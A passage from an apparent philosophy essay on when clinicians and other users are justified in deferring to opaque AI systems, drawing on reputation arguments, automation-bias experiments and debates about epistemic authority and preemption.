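If she takes the reputation at face value, she will expect the program to be right for 95% of patients when she should expect 85%. This overconfidence doesn't always change what she ought to do. If she has to choose between the program's answer and her own, and she is right for 75% of patients, she should go with the program in either case. But if she is right for 90%, her overconfidence will lead her to defer to the program even though her own judgement is more accurate.

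The result depends heavily on how many unreliable programs have a good reputation. If users noticed mistakes quickly, so that only 10% of the unreliable programs kept a good reputation, then 45 of the 50 programs with that reputation would be reliable. The physician could expect hers to be right for 92.5% of patients, close to what she believed.

She could also notice mistakes herself, without knowing how the program works. Suppose she finds out what happened to 20 patients, and the program was wrong about at most two. A reliable program would do that well about 92% of the time, and an unreliable one less than 4% of the time. Together with the program's reputation, this result would make the program about 97% likely to be reliable.

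The risk of unjustified deference depends most on whether users learn how their cases turned out. A weather forecast is opaque to nearly everyone who reads it, but everyone finds out whether it rained. A physician who refuses to prescribe an opioid because of a high risk score never learns whether the patient would have misused it. Sepsis warnings are somewhere in between. If a physician gives antibiotics after a false warning and the patient stays well, the treatment may seem to have worked. When the outcome is hidden, opacity makes the problem worse because users can't find the mistake by checking the program's reasoning either.

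### Is the belief justified anyway if the system is reliable?

An externalist such as Durán can reply that the argument leaves out what matters most, the program's reliability. On this view, if the program is reliable, the physician's belief is justified, whatever made her trust it. Cases like Mr Truetemp, who has a thermometer in his head, make this hard to accept, but some reliabilists accept it.

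Even a reliabilist, though, could doubt that the physician's belief comes from a process that is right 95% of the time. Vallor and Wu compare an expert birdwatcher with a neural network trained on millions of bird pictures. The network may well be as reliable as the expert, but a person still has to decide to believe it.

Suppose a novice downloads a bird-recognition app because it has a good reputation, and the figures for apps are the same as those for the diagnostic programs. If the process behind her belief is "believing this app", and the app is a good one, the process is right 95% of the time. But if the process is "believing whatever app has a good reputation", it is right only 85% of the time, even if she chose a good app. Reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing between these descriptions. On the second description, her belief about the bird might still be justified, since 85%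 is a fairly high success rate, but she would not be justified in being 95% confident.

The reply also doesn't help people who defer to an unreliable program. In the example, 30 of the 75 programs with a good reputation are unreliable, so if the programs have equal numbers of users, two users in five are deferring to an unreliable one. An externalist may well agree that their beliefs aren't justified. The other three in five have the same evidence and behave in the same way, and no user can tell which group she is in. So the reply shows at most that some people who defer because of a program's reputation have justified beliefs, and it gives no user a reason to think she is one of them.

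### Why are thermometers different?

People believe thermometers without testing them, and few could explain how a digital one works. Most know only that thermometers are generally accurate. If it is unjustified to believe a diagnostic program because of its reputation for accuracy, it seems that believing a thermometer must be unjustified too, which is absurd.

The comparison shows that an opaque process and a second-hand reputation aren't enough to make deference unjustified. Duede would resist the comparison, because he thinks that what justifies scientists in relying on an instrument can't justify them in relying on deep learning. But a simpler difference is that it is hard for a bad thermometer to keep a good reputation. A parent whose thermometer shows 35 degrees when a child is obviously feverish will try another one, and laboratories can check a thermometer against melting ice. A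 thermometer also does the same simple job every time, so its past performance is a good guide to how well it works now.

Suppose that half of all thermometers are good, that 99% of the good ones have a good reputation, and that only 2% of the bad ones do. Then a thermometer with a good reputation has a 98% chance of being good. People can reasonably defer to it almost completely, even if they can't explain why its reputation is so trustworthy.

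A diagnostic program could earn a reputation of the same quality. Hospitals would have to test it on their own patients, follow up the patients it cleared as well as those it flagged, and tell one another about the failures. They would have to keep doing this because a model, unlike a thermometer, can become less accurate when the patient population changes, for example when a hospital starts admitting older patients. Vallor and Wu warn of this problem and recommend checking from time to time that the model still fits the population it serves.

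### How far can reputation count as evidence?

The remaining reply, that a reputation is evidence of reliability and so gives people grounds for deferring, is correct, and the original argument therefore claims too much. In the example, learning that a program has a good reputation raises the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 60%, and its expected accuracy from 82.5% to 85%. A program without a good reputation has only a 20% chance of being reliable and an expected accuracy of 75%, so a physician choosing between the two should prefer the one with the good reputation.

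But the evidence is weaker than it may feel, especially when she hears the same praise many times. If ten people had each tested the program independently, and each favourable report carried as much weight as the reputation does in the example, the chance that it is reliable would rise to about 98%. If nine of them were only repeating the tenth, it would stay at 60%. The two situations can sound the same to her. As with Hardwig's chains of authority, someone at the end must have the evidence, in this case of how often the program is right.

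A system's reputation can also be well founded but concern a different question from the one a person needs answered. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would be better for her. An algorithm recommends palliative care, which would relieve her symptoms but isn't meant to slow the disease. Bob can't explain the recommendation to her, but he follows it because studies have shown that, on average, the algorithm's recommendations lead to better outcomes than the judgement of physicians working alone.

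Bob has much more than a reputation to go on if he has read those studies, but if he has only heard that they exist, he is relying on a reputation that he could check in an afternoon. Either way, the algorithm is designed to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. It could be excellent at that and still recommend the wrong treatment for someone who cares most about one date. Muralidharan and colleagues assume the algorithm is reliable on factual questions. They object that a treatment should fit the patient's own values, and that she should be able to see why it does. But the case also shows how people can defer to a system on a question nobody has tested it on because it earned a reputation on a different one.

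The argument still supports a claim about degrees of confidence. A user who knows only a system's reputation is justified in trusting it only as much as that reputation warrants, which depends on how often unreliable systems get the same reputation. Any trust beyond that is unjustified. This excess trust is likely to be greatest for systems such as opioid scores, because users rarely see how a case would otherwise have turned out, outsiders can't test the system, and several institutions may act on the same number.

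Under this weaker claim, believing a program one hasn't tested isn't always a mistake. The physician in the example makes no mistake if she treats her program as 85% accurate, even if it turns out to be one of the bad ones. If she treats it as 95% accurate and it is, her belief is correct only by luck.

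## What do experiments show about deference to automated advice?

Part of the argument from reputation is that users rarely notice an opaque system's errors, and that how much they defer to it depends on its reputation, not its reliability. Researchers who test such claims look for two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, even against other evidence, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgement.

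To test for automation bias, researchers have to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. Following a wrong answer doesn't by itself show bias. If a program is right 95% of the time and a physician can't tell which answers are wrong, she will follow some wrong ones, but she may still do better than she would alone.

### Two rates

Experiments need to measure which recommendations people follow as well as how often they follow them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a program that is right two-thirds of the time, and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. These people can be right every time if they reject only wrong recommendations, but they will be right a third of the time if they reject only right ones.

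The clearest experiments ask people for an answer, show them the advice and then let them change their minds. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the advice is wrong.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both rates. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that unless people answer once before seeing the advice, researchers can't tell whether they followed it or would have given the same answer anyway.

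Suppose a physician judges whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, then sees a program's answers. They agree on 60 patients and are both right on 50 of those. Of the other 40 patients, the program is right on 30 and she is right on 10. She switches to the program's answer for 18 of the 30, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She switches for 2 of the 10 and keeps her own answer for the other 8, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. She ends up right on 50 + 18 + 8 = 76 patients, compared with 60 before she saw the advice. A colleague who starts with the same answers also switches 20 times, but for 15 of the 30 and 5 of the 10. Both his rates are 50%, so when he and the program disagree, he is as likely to switch when the program is wrong as when it is right. He ends up right on 70 patients.

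A third physician who always switched would have a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible, but would be right about 80 patients. The first physician is better at telling right advice from wrong, yet she would have been right more often if she had always deferred. So someone who rarely resists wrong advice is not necessarily using a program badly.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

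The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) on automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

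Experience made a bigger difference in a later experiment. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate that differed from it by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random. The ten early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. For the ten advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The early-stage residents did worse with the misleading estimates even though they had less confidence in them (a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the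 sound ones).

Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to prevent people from deferring to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other group's were free of errors. The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

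Since three of the cases had the same advice in both groups, the gap on the other three was probably about 23 points. But the trial had no group without advice, so it's unclear how much of this gap comes from wrong advice doing harm. Physicians who would score 62% on those three cases without advice might score 85% with right advice. If they ignored wrong advice, they would still score 62% with it, and the gap would be 23 points even though the wrong advice did no harm. The experiment by Atman and colleagues has the same limitation.

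Studies that compare the same people with and without advice avoid this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program and once without. The researchers chose scans so that half contained at least one of the program's own false alarms, rather than planting errors. Without the program, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of places it had wrongly flagged. With the program, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

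The least experienced radiologists gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readings the drop could be chance.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also compares people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If those changes stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the feedback would help participants overall as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students. In another reader study, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed 128 of 500 diagnoses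 after seeing a language model's output, 104 of them correctly and 24 incorrectly. So wrong advice can mislead people even when using the program makes them more accurate overall.

These results support the claim that users often miss errors, but not the claim that opacity is the main reason. The advanced residents knew no more than the beginners about how the system produced its estimates. They did better because they knew enough about breast scans to judge the cases themselves.

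Deference also depends on what other evidence users can check. Hanhart and Zohar describe how Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three hospital departments. In one, the radiologists regularly investigated outputs they disagreed with, because they could look at neighbouring slices of a chest CT scan and compare earlier images. In the other two, they either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. A single hand X-ray, for example, gave them almost nothing to check the output against.

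### Changing the reputation but not the answers

To test whether a system's reputation itself causes deference, researchers have to change what people hear about the system while keeping its answers the same. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, did this with 1,994 people recruited online. Each participant read about someone who had been on a speed date, predicted whether that person would want to see the date again, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All of these statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that gave the same answers about the 40 dates in the experiment.

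In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants followed the model modestly more when its stated accuracy was high. Those who were told nothing about its accuracy ended up agreeing with it about 75% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change that rate, and a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised it to only about 80%.

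Halfway through the experiment, participants learned that the model had been right about 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, its stated accuracy mattered less. In a second experiment by Yin and colleagues, some participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, and its stated accuracy then had at most a very small effect. Paying participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference, but we can infer little from such small stakes about decisions in a hospital.

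Reputation affects deference even when a system's answers stay the same, as the argument claims. But its claim that deference doesn't depend on reliability is too strong. People changed their behaviour when they saw how well the model performed, and they also respond to the quality of individual answers. Hanhart and Zohar cite a study in which dermatologists took a program's advice more readily when it was sound than when it was mistaken. The argument is more plausible for systems such as opioid scores, which give users little information about how well the system performs or whether a particular score is right.

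A program's stated accuracy is an average, so people can't use it to decide which answers to reject. A confidence score for each answer might help, but Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced whether people followed it more than its confidence did. This is worrying if the confidence scores are good, because people are then giving less weight to the information that distinguishes one case from another.

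In a more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two kinds of information separately, but the case ratings probably helped more, since the benchmark figure was the same for right and wrong recommendations. The benchmark figure might still have helped by making physicians more careful about all the recommendations.

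### Adding explanations

Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, or just make all advice more convincing, depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. The participants chose the right panel 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. An explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

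The same researchers then gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right about 60% of the questions. Among people who saw only the AI's answers, 62.5% of responses agreed with it when it was right, and 27.5% were correct when it was wrong. When a language model's explanation accompanied the answers, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The explanations helped people both follow right answers and correct wrong ones, though people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The explanations may have helped because a reader can check each step of a written argument against the question, which is harder to do with a verbal description of a visual pattern.

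In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affected 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real patients. Some worked without a language model. The others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, including any mistakes, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. The gains from the bare diagnosis and the list were 5.0 and 2.5 points, and either could have been due to chance.

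Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors, but this is convincing only in comparison with seeing its list of possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw a bare diagnosis did no worse, at 25.0% or 30.6% depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the list gave its top diagnosis in at least 63.3% of cases when it was wrong.

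GPT-4 also diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the benefit may have come from better answers. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. But it made no significant difference in cases where the output was equally correct in all three forms.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Hanhart and Zohar describe a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were alone. Image-based explanations showed the model focusing on irrelevant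 features, but the clinicians recovered none of the lost accuracy. Two-thirds of them hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people trusted a prediction more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The tasks differed, so neither result establishes people's general attitude to algorithms.

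In the visual puzzles, participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and were told that the AI had been about 76% accurate. If it had stayed that accurate, always accepting its answer would have doubled their score, but they reached only 49.8% with its advice. The more confident participants were at first, the less likely they were to switch.

Physicians may underuse language models in the same way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Aversion may not explain all of that gap, since some physicians may not have known how to get good answers from the model. Spitzer and colleagues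 also found that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

He and colleagues wondered whether people underuse accurate systems because they don't understand accuracy figures. In two experiments on loan decisions, with 281 and 248 participants, they tested whether analogies explaining what 75% accuracy means would help people rely on a system more appropriately. The analogies didn't help. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own skill, in which case they could understand the system's accuracy perfectly and still defer too little.

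People also do badly if they match their rate of agreement to a system's accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a user who can't tell which answers are wrong accepts 80% of them at random and reverses the rest. She will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Accepting every answer seems less cautious, but it would make her right 80% of the time.

Most of these experiments used written cases or old scans, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so behaviour in a clinic may be different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, although they could have relied on it whenever it suggested what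 they would usually write.

### Can an experiment show that deference is unjustified?

An experiment can show that people followed wrong advice, but not that they lacked adequate grounds for following it. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions. The system was then correct on 28 of the next 40 mammograms, or 70%, and a system with that success rate would get the first ten right only about 3% of the time. The radiologists therefore had some reason to think it was more accurate than it was. They also had the mammograms in front of them, but their error rate doesn't show whether they gave those enough weight, because that depends on how good their evidence was.

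Experiments also count a correct answer as a success regardless of the person's reasons for giving it. When a participant switches to the program's correct answer, her relative AI reliance rises by the same amount whether she trusted the program because a stranger praised it or because she had studied its record.

People may appear to defer to automated advice without believing it. Two radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said that they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. A researcher who saw only their recommendations would count them as deferring to the program.

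Researchers could get closer to the question by varying the quality of people's evidence and measuring their confidence. For example, they could give one group ten independent reports that a program is accurate, and another group a single report that ten people had repeated. If both groups were equally confident in the program, at least one would be judging the evidence badly. Someone who thinks justification requires good reasons might then call the second group's deference unjustified, while an externalist would first ask whether the program was reliable. No measurement of the participants could settle which view of justification is right.

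## When should someone who cannot check a system defer to it?

Suppose the physician examines a patient and concludes that he doesn't have sepsis, and then the program warns that he does. She can't follow how the program reached its conclusion, but her hospital has tested it well, and she knows that it is right more often than she is. She could put her own opinion aside and believe the warning. Or she could weigh the warning as evidence alongside the patient's pulse, temperature and everything else she has noticed. Philosophers have argued about the same choice when the advice comes from a human expert.

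### Replacing reasons or weighing them

The view that she should put her opinion aside comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz discusses two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and decides. If they then treated his decision as one more reason alongside their original ones, they would count the original reasons twice, because his decision already reflects them. So the decision *preempts* their reasons, meaning it replaces them.

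Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in a 2012 book. On the resulting view, preemptionism, a layperson should normally adopt an authority's view. The fact that the authority holds that view should also replace all the layperson's own reasons on the subject (Jäger, *Epistemic Authority*, 2022). The main support for preemptionism is the track-record argument. If an authority is right much more often than you are, you will do best by always adopting its view, because also weighing your own reasons will sometimes lead you away from a correct answer.

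Preemptionists allow some exceptions. Zagzebski says that if a doctor whose advice used to be sensible tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, another preemptionist, says a layperson can check without expertise whether other authorities disagree, whether the authority has made a logical mistake, and whether the claim has false implications for some other subject. Jäger adds that an authority has to be well ahead of the layperson. Someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

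Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and other critics think preemption gives authorities too much weight. On the rival *total evidence* view, an authority's opinion can count for a great deal, but a person should weigh it alongside her other reasons.

### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose that half of the patients in question have sepsis, so the odds are even before anyone looks at the evidence. The program is right about 95% of them and the physician about 80%, and each is equally good with sick and healthy patients. Their errors are independent, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other. Out of 100 patients, the results would be:

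| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 76 | 19 |
| Program wrong | 4 | 1 |

The physician and the program disagree on 23 patients, and the program is right for 19 of them. So when they disagree, the program has about an 83% chance of being right. A physician who follows the preemptionist sets her own opinion aside and stays 95% confident in the program.

On both views she should believe the program, and the track-record argument is correct on that point. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right for 95 patients. If she overrides it in 10 of the 23 disagreements, chosen at random, she can expect to be right for only 88 or 89.

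But preemption gives her the wrong degree of confidence. The 95% figure is an average over all the patients, including the 77 on whom she and the program agree. The program is right on 76 of those 77, or about 99%. So preemption makes her too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. This matters if her decision requires a particular level of certainty, such as 90%.

Other evidence can change which answer she should believe. Suppose a colleague, who is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, examines the patient and agrees with her. The odds in favour of the program fall to 19 to 16, a probability of 54%. If a second colleague agrees, they fall to 19 to 64, and the program is probably wrong. A preemptionist could say that three physicians together are also an authority, so the layperson may reconsider. But somebody has to weigh the physicians'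 opinions against the program's to know that three are enough and two aren't.

The result changes if the physician and the program tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they both rely on the same faulty blood test or because the program learned from physicians' diagnoses. Suppose that out of 600 patients the program is wrong about 30 and the physician about 120, the same error rates as before. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 6 patients. If they are instead both wrong about 25, the physician alone is wrong about 95 and the program alone about 5. The program is then right in 95 of the 100 cases where they disagree and in 475 of the 500 where they agree. Both rates are 95%, exactly the preemptionist's figure.

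In this case she agrees with five-sixths of the program's correct answers and five-sixths of its mistakes, so her opinion is no evidence of whether the program is right. Preemption then gives the right confidence every time. If she shared more of its mistakes, her disagreement would be a reason to trust the program more. If they never made the same mistake, the program would always be right when they agreed, but right only 80% of the time when they disagreed.

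Whether a physician should set aside her opinion depends on how much her evidence overlaps with the program's. If she has only read the same chart, her opinion may add very little. If she has noticed that the patient is confused, which the program has no record of, she is likely to make different errors and her opinion should count for more. A hospital could estimate the overlap by recording physicians' opinions before they see the program's output and counting the mistakes they share with it.

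Preemption also has a practical argument in its favor, because people often weigh advice badly. In the experiments with visual puzzles and with radiologists, people who judged each answer for themselves did worse than they would have by always accepting the system's answer. Some users might therefore do best to always accept it. But this argument is about which answer users should choose, and it doesn't show that they should be 95% confident in that answer when they have good evidence against it.

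### Lange on artificial authorities

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should treat some AI systems as authorities and, if so, whether preemption is the right response. He starts from Jäger's definition, in which a person's epistemic authority on a given subject at a given time is someone she correctly believes to be able and prepared to help her reach goals such as true belief. This ability must come from being in a much better position than she is.

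Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify as *artificial epistemic authorities* if authority depends on being in a better epistemic position than their users, and not on having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Such systems already give reliable advice in roles that experts used to fill, and in some narrow fields they make fewer mistakes than people do. The gap between a system and its users is like the gap between an expert and a layperson. Lange also mentions that experts, like machines, are often opaque to the people who rely on them, but this similarity isn't a reason to treat a system as an authority, since a fortune-teller's methods are opaque too.

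*AI preemptionism* is the view that a user should replace her own reasons with an AI system's output. Lange thinks it looks even more attractive than preemption by human experts. A program for a narrow task doesn't get tired, lacks some human biases and may improve faster than a person could. He adds that these systems are free of social and economic pressures, but the companies that sell them face those pressures and decide which data to train the systems on and which results to publish.

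Lange rejects AI preemptionism because of three objections that other philosophers have raised against preemption in general. He thinks all three are stronger when the system is opaque.

The first objection is that an authority may have overlooked a reason that the layperson has. If the authority is an opaque program, she may be unable to tell whether its output reflects that reason, and Lange fears that its excellent record will lead her to assume that it does. The calculation above supports this objection because it shows how much accuracy she can lose by ignoring evidence that the program lacks.

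The second objection, from Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community. A cult member who has replaced all her reasons with the leader's opinions has no reasons left to doubt him. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI because systems can select what people see, and because they don't hesitate or show their reasoning, so users miss the signs that often reveal a bad human authority. Users of a program that displays only a label or a score do miss these signs, but this is less true of language models, which can contradict themselves in ways that an attentive user will notice.

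Thirdly, preemption cuts people off from their own reasons. Someone who accepts an expert's view can often learn at least part of the expert's reasoning. A doctor who adopts an opaque program's diagnosis gives up her own reasoning and may not even learn which symptoms counted most. A preemptionist can reply that the doctor may still remember and think about her reasons, as long as they don't decide what she believes. The objection also concerns how well she understands the case, and she could understand it less and still be right more often.

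In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view of deference to AI. The system's output is a *contributory* reason, which the user combines with her other reasons. By default she should defer to an artificial epistemic authority, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference if:

- the question is outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
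- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it; or
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange says this view has several advantages. Experts have to remain active enough to notice when one of these conditions applies, which helps them keep their skills. The view also justifies human oversight without appealing to moral or political values, since somebody has to catch the cases where deference would lead to error. And it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable. The first advantage is less certain than the others. If the program is right for 95% of patients, a physician who defers by default may lose her skill even though the theory requires her to stay alert.

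The rule is also closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. Suppose the physician disagrees with the program after reading the same chart. She isn't comparably reliable and has no reasons that the program lacked, so none of the four conditions applies, and under the rule she should defer. The rule doesn't specify whether she should be 83% or 95% confident. A preemptionist could accept the first three conditions with little difficulty, since they resemble the checks that Grundmann already allows.

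The important difference is the fourth condition, which lets the physician take her own evidence about the patient into account. This condition is hard to apply to an opaque system because she has to judge what information the system used. But a list of its inputs may be enough for that, even if she can't follow its computation.

Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks some medical imaging programs come close, if they have a narrow task and have gone through rigorous clinical testing, and if clinicians have a way to question odd results.

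### Does a machine have to be an authority?

Rico Hauswald has argued that people should revise the idea of an epistemic authority so that machines can count. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a thesis on applying social epistemology to AI, reports that Hauswald defines an authority as something that indicates the truth so strongly that a person should adopt the belief it points to. A sepsis program could meet this definition without believing or knowing anything. Bell objects that tree rings could meet it too, since they are a very good indication of a tree's age, and it seems wrong to call them an authority.

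Bell's example also shows a problem for AI preemptionism. Preemption made sense for the arbitrator because he had already considered the two people's reasons, which tree rings can't do. If someone finds a letter that says when the tree was planted, she should weigh it along with the rings, however reliable the rings are. So if a program is an authority only in Hauswald's sense, its authority gives users no reason to discard evidence that it didn't use.

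In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini take the opposite view to Hauswald and deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, these systems can have at most a weak authority, in certain contexts. The physician can leave this question open, because the 83% in the example depends on how often the program is right and which mistakes she shares with it, not on whether it counts as an authority.

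Ross is more concerned with when it is ethical to use an opaque system at all. She adapts Hardwig's description of the layperson's position to AI, describing a situation in which neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody could explain the opaque model in the time available. If a simple scoring rule that physicians can follow detects sepsis as well as the opaque program, the hospital should normally prefer the rule.

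These conditions show that there is no good alternative to the opaque system, but a broken program could meet all of them. Ross therefore adds that people need ways to verify that a system is trustworthy, as they have for human experts.

Ross also proposes three questions to ask before using an opaque system. Is the context ethically significant? Could a transparent process do the task equally well? Do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all? The last part of the third question seems backwards. If nobody forecasts a flood, people may drown, and this serious harm is a reason to use the forecasting system. On Ross's wording, it would make the system harder to justify.

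### Which of Goldman's tests work on a machine?

So far the physician has known how reliable the program is, but most users don't. Choosing between two AI systems in a field one doesn't know is difficult, and Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI problem." Goldman discussed the human version in his 2001 paper *Experts*. He suggested that a novice choosing between two experts can consider their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess expertise have judged them (including through credentials), any interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right.

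Bell argues that agreement, track record and bias matter for machines, as they do for people, because they help show whether a source is likely to be right. This reason applies even though machines probably lack beliefs.

*Track record* is the test that works best on a machine. Goldman pointed out that a novice may be able to check a prediction she could never have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. A program is even easier to test than an astronomer, because people can run it on thousands of old cases in a day. But a patient or a busy physician can't do this herself, so she depends on someone else to run the test and publish the results. If the company then changes the program, results from the old version may no longer be a good guide.

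*Agreement* is useful only if the sources are independent. Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs, training them on different data and seeing whether they reach the same answer. Suppose three programs each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and yes and no are again equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they all agree, the chance that they are right is about 99.9%. If they learned from the same mislabelled records and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 90%. Using different designs isn't enough to make the models independent. Wu and Zhang's four kinds of classifier all learned from the same photographs, so agreement between them wouldn't have revealed what was wrong with the photographs.

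Testing for *interests and biases* means looking at the company as well as the program. A layperson can ask who sells the program and who paid for the tests. Bell suggests that the closest thing to a bias in the program itself is an inappropriate gap in its training data. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a program that detects skin cancer and had learned mainly from pictures of people with light skin. A physician who knows this has good reason to doubt its answers about patients with darker skin, even if she doesn't understand neural networks. But she can raise this doubt only if the developers say whose pictures they used.

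*Arguments* help a novice least. The sepsis program offers none, and a language model can reply fluently to almost any objection, whether or not its original answer was right. The quality of its many replies is therefore a poor guide for someone who can't check them. This makes it harder to use a method open to Goldman's novice, who might compare how well two experts answer each other's objections.

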